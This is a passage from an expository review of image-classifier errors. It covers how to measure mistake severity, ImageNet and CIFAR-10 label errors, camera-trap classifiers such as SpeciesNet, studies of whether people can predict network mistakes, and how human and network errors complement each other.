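The network without dropout has the lower average severity, mainly because it makes 33 more mild mistakes, which lower the average. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) gives an extreme example, in which a model that gets one picture wrong, calling a maple a rocket, scores worse than a model that gets every picture wrong by calling maples oaks.

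Averaging over all pictures avoids this, but the score then mostly measures accuracy again. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) therefore argues that a method should lower the severity of mistakes without making more of them. *Hier-COS* (2025) adds that lopsided trees distort the average. The CIFAR-10 tree is lopsided because the frog has no close relative among the classes, so even the mildest mistake on a frog picture scores 3.

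Making mistakes less severe may not require giving up accuracy. *H²EDL* (2026) describes a method that penalizes a label at every level of the tree where its branch looks implausible. On photographs of aircraft, 46.2% of the method's wrong labels were still from the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for ordinary training, and the two were about equally accurate. But aircraft from one manufacturer often look alike, so this result doesn't show that the method would stop a network from labeling deer as frogs.

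### Five people and 676 mistakes

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, went through the pictures themselves. They took a very large network that was 89.5% accurate on ImageNet and tested it on about 20,000 photographs for which earlier reviewers had recorded every acceptable label, not just the official one. It still seemed to make 676 mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them, arguing over the ones that split the panel:

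| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or unclear answer, or a faulty official label | 298 | 44% |
| Minor mistake | about 224 | 33% |
| Major mistake | about 154 | 23% |

A mistake counted as "major" if it would be obvious to anyone who understood the class definitions. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle was major, while calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees was minor, since both are big white dogs.

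In 64% of the 378 real mistakes, the network confused two similar classes. In another 14%, the picture showed something with no ImageNet label, and the network chose the label of something similar, as when it called a chinchilla a hamster. In about 14%, the panel suspected that the surroundings had misled the network. In the rest, the picture showed an atypical example of its class.

The panel's verdicts are a rare check on the WordNet tree. The panel attributed 81% of mistakes to similar classes when the two labels were one step apart in the tree, and still 54% when they were three steps apart. It also treated one confusion between a goblet and a vase as a fine distinction, though the two are four steps apart. So a low score is fairly good evidence that a mistake is understandable, but a high score is poor evidence that it isn't.

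The panel's members could see the network's answer and how confident it was, which may have made some answers look more plausible. They also weren't experts on animals. On a set of pictures that both people and the network labelled, the network got 97.4% of the plants and animals right and the best person got 95.4%, so the reviewers may sometimes have been worse at identifying animals than the network they were checking.

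### Has severity really stayed the same?

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, turned the panel's categories into a program and ran it on 962 networks. They sorted most of ImageNet's classes into 161 groups, rather than a tree, by whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse them. The program first removes answers that are actually correct, then looks for the mildest explanation of each remaining mistake. It counts a mistake as a severe failure only if it finds no explanation.

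In more accurate networks, a smaller share of failures were severe, and that share fell fastest for networks trained on the largest picture collections. This result and the apparently conflicting one from Bertinetto and colleagues can both be right, because Bertinetto's average counted every departure from the official label. If a photograph shows an ox beside a fence and the official label is "ox", the answer "fence" scores as a very severe mistake. Peychev and colleagues found that such pictures make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes as networks improve, up to 60%. That could have kept the average high even while the real mistakes became milder.

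For plants and animals, confusions within a group explained up to 88% of a network's mistakes, compared with up to 50% for manufactured things. This is the best evidence from ordinary photographs that good classifiers mostly confuse animals that look alike to people. But the 88% figure partly reflects ImageNet's list of categories, which includes many near-identical species and breeds and so offers many chances for that kind of mistake, while CIFAR-10 offers few. The program is also deliberately lenient, and its explanation matched that of Vasudevan and colleagues' panel for 73% of the mistakes that both could explain.

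### When the label is the mistake

Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked 20 wildlife specialists to check ImageNet's 13,450 test photographs of wild animals, which cover 269 classes. They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in five classes more than 90% were wrong.

Many of these errors arose because the people who built the collection confused animals that look alike. In the class "crane", 22% of the pictures show herons and egrets. In "centipede", 60% of the pictures are wrong, and most of those show millipedes or furry caterpillars, which are about as distantly related to centipedes as fish are to humans. Other errors come from ambiguous names. The kit fox is a species, but almost every picture labeled "kit fox" shows the young of some other fox, because "kit" also means a fox cub.

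Wrong labels affect the comparison with people in both directions. If a picture of an egret is labelled "crane", a network that answers "egret" is marked wrong. But a network can also learn the labellers' mistakes and be marked right for repeating them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that, on test pictures with wrong labels, larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often.

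The problem extends beyond wildlife. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set, which researchers normally use for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the pictures needed more than one label. With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for ordinary classifiers and by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models, so the old labels had made the multimodal models look worse than they were. One picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper was really a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

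CIFAR-10 is labeled more accurately. Northcutt and colleagues used a program to flag 275 suspicious test photographs and showed each to five people, who rejected the official label on 54. So few wrong labels hardly matter for Higham and Higham's network, which made about 1,890 mistakes. But if a network makes only 40 mistakes, the test set may contain more wrong labels than that.

At least one strange confusion came from a wrong label. Wexler (2017), in *Facets*, describes a tool that shows the photographs in each cell of a confusion matrix. Among the CIFAR-10 pictures labeled as cats that a network had classified as frogs, Wexler's team found one that showed a frog. Nobody has published the same check on Higham and Higham's 39 deer, but only 54 of the 10,000 pictures have doubtful labels, so wrong labels could explain few of the 39.

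### Classifiers in the field

Biologists now use classifiers to sort camera-trap pictures, the kind Beery and colleagues used to study backgrounds. One of the main classifiers is SpeciesNet, which Google trained on more than 65 million images. *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026) shows how to run it on pictures from the Atlas of Living Australia.

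According to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*, SpeciesNet finds 99.4% of the pictures that contain animals. It names a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are right. If these rates apply to the same pictures, out of 100 animals it names about 78 correctly and 5 wrongly, and names no species for the other 17. Using a broader category from the category tree in those cases is sensible, because "some kind of deer" is more useful to a biologist than the wrong species of deer.

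These totals don't show which animals the model mistakes for which. The five wrong answers could be confusions between two similar wallabies, or wallabies labelled as foxes. Only the second kind of mistake would affect a survey of foxes. Averages can also hide poor performance on particular species. *An Evaluation of SpeciesNet on Leopard Classification*, a research poster, reports that the model fails on leopards, though a poster about one species is weak evidence.

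The list of labels also matters in the field. Magaldi et al. (2026) expanded a classifier for African forests from 35 classes to 64 because the old list was too coarse for places with tree-living primates, birds or livestock. A classifier with no label for goats has to give a goat some other label, and training on the old list can't correct that error.

### When the standards disagree

We now have four ways to judge a mistake: its distance in a tree, how often people make it, what an expert says on seeing the picture, and what it costs in use. They often agree. Calling a deer a truck is bad by all of them. The cases where they part are more useful for choosing between them:

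| Mistake | In a category tree | To an untrained eye | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblet called a vase | far apart | natural | almost none |
| Centipede called a millipede | far apart | natural | small, except in a survey of either |
| Deer called a frog | far apart | strange, if the picture is clear | depends on the use |
| Poisonous mushroom called an edible relative | very close | natural | possibly death |

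A tree is easy to use and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't take the pictures into account. Human confusion rates are closer to what most people mean by a reasonable mistake, but they depend on who the people are. Untrained people, for example, mix up terriers mainly because they don't know the names. Unlike the other two methods, an expert can allow for a blurred picture or a wrong label, but it took five people to review one network's 676 mistakes. For the deer labeled as frogs, reviewing the photographs would be the most informative method, and the 39 photographs would take an afternoon.

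None of the three accounts for how much harm a mistake does. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) points out that WordNet's similarities are the same for every task and may not be very informative for tasks that need expertise. In *H²EDL*'s medical example, confusing two kinds of harmless mole has very different consequences in a clinic from calling a melanoma harmless. The second mistake is terrible, even though it is easy to understand because a melanoma can look much like a mole.

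A category tree would also rate confusing a death cap with some edible mushrooms as one of the mildest possible mistakes, because they belong to the same genus. If a classifier gives a mushroom a 95% chance of being edible and a 5% chance of being a death cap, and we count a wasted mushroom as a loss of 1 and a fatal meal as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 50 for answering "edible" and 0.95 for answering "death cap". "Death cap" is therefore the better answer, even though it is probably wrong. Tree distances could never lead to that answer, because they are the same in both directions and can't overturn a label that has more than half the probability.

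## Whether people can predict a network's mistakes, and when unlike mistakes help

A mistake usually does less harm if someone expects it. A biologist who knows that a classifier mixes up two similar wallaby species can check those labels by hand, but probably wouldn't think to check whether pictures labeled "frog" show deer. So it matters whether people can guess which pictures a network will get wrong, and which labels it will give them.

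### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 people to test whether people can predict a network's mistakes. In most of them, participants heard that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and had to guess those answers. Other researchers had made the pictures to fool networks. Some were abstract patterns that AlexNet labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Others were digits, photographs or three-dimensional objects, altered so that a network mislabelled them.

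In the first experiment, people saw 48 of the patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 patterns. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines will classify images, even images designed to fool them.

For most of the experiments, they reported how many people did better than chance, which doesn't show how often people were right. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement from the same data:

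| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Pattern: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Pattern: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Pattern: "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Pick which of eight patches of static fits a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
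| Altered digit: guess the network's digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photograph with a small altered patch: network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D object: network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

When people chose from 48 labels, they matched the network's label about five times as often as expected by chance, but they still missed it on nine patterns out of ten. A person needed only two matches in 48 to count as beating chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people would have met that standard by guessing without seeing the patterns.

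They also tested whether the random alternatives had made guessing easier, by showing people ten of the patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted something visible in the pattern, the figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, a network labelled a pattern showing a bright orange curve as a volcano. "Volcano" stands out in a random list, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can have an orange curve too.

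Dujmović and colleagues picked these alternatives by eye, and with good enough decoys they could push agreement as low as they liked. In another of their experiments, using images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement fell below chance. The result depends on the list of labels, as Tversky would have expected, so neither 74% nor 28.5% measures how predictable networks are in general.

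When a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels a deer, the obvious guess is that it chose "horse". That guess would have been right for 33 of the 177 deer (19%) that Higham and Higham's better network got wrong, compared with 11% for guessing at random among the nine wrong labels. A person who could see the photographs might do better, but nobody has tested this on those deer.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that such mistakes seem strange partly because people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to pick a label from its list, so "bagel" may mean only that a golden blob looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. This is a fair defence of labels given to meaningless patterns, but a weaker one for the deer, because the right label was available.

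### Small changes that sway people too

Adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly to fool networks, are the usual evidence that networks see very differently from people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether these images affect people too. The researchers altered photographs of cats so that ten networks labelled them as dogs, and photographs of dogs so that the networks labelled them as cats. They did the same with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbages. They also gave each network an input filter that imitates the blur at the edges of human vision, to steer the changes towards details that people can see.

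In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between the two labels. Any alteration might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed control photographs in which only the alteration was upside down. These controls hardly affected the networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered photographs than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the controls.

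In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an airplane, altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the label that the alteration aimed at more than half the time, so the alteration did more than degrade the image.

Elsayed and colleagues left out photographs with large green lawns because nearly all of them showed dogs, so people could have guessed "dog" from the colour. People in a hurry, like networks, may therefore use the background as a clue.

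Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report a first experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. They estimate that the alterations raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down controls. But the alterations were large enough to notice and may have covered important parts of the animals.

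In three further experiments, with about 390 people in each, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes and set no time limit. People saw two versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph could show something else, such as an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Across all sizes of change, people chose the version that the networks scored higher for the category in question about 54% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

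The smallest change moved each colour value by no more than two of its 256 levels. With that change, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the changes chose it 85% of the time. The alterations shifted people's choices slightly, but people asked to label an altered picture made few errors, even with the largest changes.

These results show that people respond to some of the same patterns as networks, and in the same direction, but give them far less weight. That rules out the strongest version of the claim that such errors are alien, which is that networks respond to patterns that have no effect on people. But a bias of two choices in a hundred is far too weak to help anyone predict what a network will do with a particular picture.

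### Expecting a model to fail

People often need to know only when to trust a model, not which wrong answer it would give. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats this knowledge as a rule in the user's head for which inputs the system will get right. People learn the rule from experience, and a good one can greatly improve how well the person and system perform together. The paper focuses on how an update to the system can make the rule wrong.

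Higham and Higham's two networks show how this could happen. Suppose someone had used the network without dropout and learned that it labelled 31 out of a thousand deer as dogs. If they upgraded to the network with dropout, accuracy would rise slightly, but the new network would label only ten deer as dogs and more as frogs, so the user would be checking the wrong labels.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such expectations about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. They trained a program to predict people's revisions and used its predictions to score eight language models:

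score for one question = *b* if the model is right, or α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong

Here *b* is the predicted human belief that the model will be right, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters. The researchers averaged these scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. An α of 1 suits someone who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and at that setting GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. An α of 99 suits someone who wants to be 99% sure, and at that setting GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

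When α is that large, the score is close to how much people, on average, doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 60% chance on questions it got wrong. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the best model at that setting scored only 0.392, so people predicted the mistakes of all eight models poorly. The models are also old now, and people have had two more years to get used to their successors.

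Surprising errors may not put people off much more than expected ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on the simplest diagrams, which a person would find easy, and 25 cents after errors on the hardest ones, a difference that could have been chance.

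Explaining a model's guess may not help people notice when it is wrong. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had people guess ages from photographs with a model's help. Seeing the model's guess made people more accurate. Highlighting the parts of the picture behind the guess didn't change their accuracy or their trust in the model, and neither did random highlighting.

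### Two observers who fail on different pictures

If two observers are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of the images (10% of 10%). That share rises to 10% if they are wrong on exactly the same images, and the second observer then can't correct any of the first one's mistakes.

Two observers with independent errors are more accurate together only if we can tell which one to believe when they disagree. One is right and the other wrong on 18% of images, and if we settle those by tossing a coin, overall accuracy is still 90%. But when the two give the same label, it is right at least 98.8% of the time, so checking only the images they disagree about would catch nearly all the errors.

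Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, measured the gain on CIFAR-10, using the hurried workers from CIFAR-10N and 13 networks trained on those workers' labels. The networks were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate and the workers about 82%. These are the results of adding a partner to one ordinary network with an accuracy of 85.0%:

| Partner | Accuracy if we always knew whom to believe | Accuracy with a simple rule |
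|---|---|---|
| One worker | 95.8% | 90.1% |
| Majority vote of three workers | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| The most helpful other network | 92.3% | 87.3% |

The rule replaces the network's label with the partner's whenever the network's confidence is low. One worker was less accurate than any of the networks but, as the partner, helped more than the best choice of second network.

The first column also shows how much the errors overlapped. The network and the worker both failed on 4.2% of photographs, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. The network and its most helpful partner network, which was 90% accurate, both failed on 7.7%, about five times the 1.5% expected from independent errors. These figures give an error consistency of about 0.1 for the network and the worker and 0.56 for the two networks.

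*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that beating an unaided person is too easy a test for a person working with a machine, because the person can pass it by copying a better machine. The pair should also beat the machine alone. Liu and colleagues' pairs did so, but under favourable conditions. Some of the workers' errors were probably careless clicks, which are independent of a network's errors but don't show that people see the images differently. The networks had also learned from faulty labels. If a network is 99.6% accurate, choosing perfectly between its answer and the person's could add at most 0.4 percentage points, and a rule that trusted the person too often would lower the accuracy.

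Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a mixed pair wins. They collected 28,997 labels from 145 people for noisy pictures in 16 classes, along with how confident each person was, and ran five networks on the same pictures. In their model, each observer has some evidence for every label, and ρ is the correlation between two observers' evidence. For two equally good observers, their formula comes down to:

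strength of the pair = strength of one × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Strength here means how far the evidence for the right label stands out from the noise. The correlation was about 0.7 for two people, about the same for two networks, and about 0.4 for a person and a network. Pairing two people therefore adds about 8% to their strength, and pairing a person with an equally good network adds about 20%.

The mixed pair loses its advantage if one partner is much weaker. With the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions, the full formula implies that the network must be between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as strong as a person for the mixed pair to do best. If the network is weaker than that, two people do better, and if it is stronger, two networks do. AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, was sometimes too weak.

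A mixed pair was more accurate when the model used both partners' confidence as well as their labels, and corrected for their habitual errors. Compared with using the labels alone, this raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3% on the least noisy pictures and from 63.6% to 74.8% on the noisiest.

Adding networks helps less when they make the same errors. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 skin images that every network it tested got wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, there would have been between zero and three such images. Choosing among those networks' answers cannot produce a correct answer for any of the 823, and adding a doctor helps only with the images the doctor gets right.

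### Which errors to prefer

Human-like errors are easier to catch when people decide in advance what to check. A reviewer who checked only the photographs that at least one student got wrong would have missed more than a third of the errors made by Ho-Phuoc's best network. The review would have covered every error if the network had failed only on those photographs.

Human-like errors can be harder to notice after they happen, though. Suppose a volunteer and a network label camera-trap pictures separately, and a biologist checks every picture they disagree on. The volunteer mistakes a blurred deer for a horse. If the network also labels it a horse, the mistake goes into the records. If the network labels it a frog, the biologist checks the picture, so the frog label is more useful here even though both labels are wrong.

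*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), by contrast, treats errors unlike people's as the dangerous kind. Its method adds a second program that predicts which of a classifier's answers are such errors and replaces them with a broader category. On an animal dataset, this cut such errors by about 7.7% and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 77.6%. Giving a broader category is sensible when a classifier is likely to be wrong. But the paper's example of an error that makes no sense to people is calling a dog a cat, and people also mix up the two in small photographs. A safety method that relies on separating human errors from other errors needs better evidence than intuition about which are which.

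A network's errors can be predictable without being human-like, so the two aims conflict less than they seem to. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which everyone knows how to use even though they are nothing like people. A network's confidence can also help people predict its errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the networks' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence, while the workers' accuracy on the same pictures hardly changed. Low confidence therefore marked pictures that the network was likely to get wrong and a person was not.

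The better kind of error depends on how people use the network. If a person also labels every picture, as a second reader of medical scans might, the network helps more when its errors differ from the person's, provided the two work separately and have a good way to settle disagreements. If nobody can check each answer, as with a driver who has to judge when to take over from a camera system, it helps more if the system fails in conditions that also look difficult to the driver, such as fog. Scientists who use networks as models of human vision also need human-like errors. Steyvers and colleagues note that a good adviser, by contrast, makes errors unlike a person's.
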